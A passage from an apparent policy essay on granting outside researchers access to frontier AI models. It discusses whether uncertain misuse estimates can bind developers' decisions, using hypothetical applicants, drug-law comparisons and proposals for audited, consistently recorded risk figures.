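The safety researcher's access would cost the developer the most to supervise. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* recommends developing tools to make access for outside evaluators cheaper and more secure. Such tools could also make it more practical to give access to smaller projects like hers.

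### Whether uncertain estimates can bind anyone

A fair objection is that the estimates in the revised test are too uncertain to constrain a developer's decisions. The virologist passed the test on the assumption that access had a 1% chance of speeding up a vaccine. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected benefit would fall to one life, and the chance of misuse would have to be below 1 in 10,000 even in the narrow tier. Nobody can measure either chance, so a developer could pick figures to admit a paying customer or exclude one of its critics.

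Kembery and Reed wrote in 2024 that decision-makers were very unsure how much risk a given kind of access would add for a given audience. In June 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold but could pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. The Winnipeg Free Press reported that OpenAI cited this uncertainty as one reason for releasing the model in phases.

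However, only the verdict on the virologist's request depends on such estimates. The verdict on the independent researcher's request depends on a trial of the defensive tier, the hospital network's on who controls its computers, and the safety researcher's on what she plans to publish. A reviewer could get those facts wrong, but an outsider could check them. Invented cases can't show how often real requests would depend on checkable facts, though most real requests are likely to raise questions about lower tiers and account security.

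Even a poor estimate can limit a developer that has to use it consistently. Suppose a developer records a 1 in 1,000 chance of misuse for a customer. If one of its critics then applies for the same tier with the same controls, the developer can't record 1 in 100 without pointing to a difference between the two applicants. Both figures may be wrong, but an auditor who saw them together could tell that the developer had treated the applicants unequally.

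Drug law also sets binding standards without exact figures. The eCFR rule, for example, requires only "a reasonable basis" to think a drug may help without unreasonable risk. But FDA reviewers usually have results from human trials when they make that judgement. Reviewers of AI requests have no comparable data on misuse, so their judgements deserve less trust.

Where the evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed suggest letting a group use the model for a sustained period under close monitoring. Such a trial would reveal common problems, such as careless users or badly secured accounts, but the group would be too small to measure rare misuse.

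For the worst biological risks, the objection has no complete answer. The reviewer should refuse by default unless the controls limit the possible harm, as the narrow tier does for the virologist. This default resolves uncertainty against the applicant, so it will sometimes block research that would have saved lives.

A developer that applies the test to itself could also ignore it, or complete every step using whatever figures gave the answer it wanted. Kembery and Reed want companies to define their terms precisely enough for outside watchdogs to tell when a company breaks its own procedures. For the revised test, a developer would have to record its estimates before each decision and let an independent body compare them across applicants.
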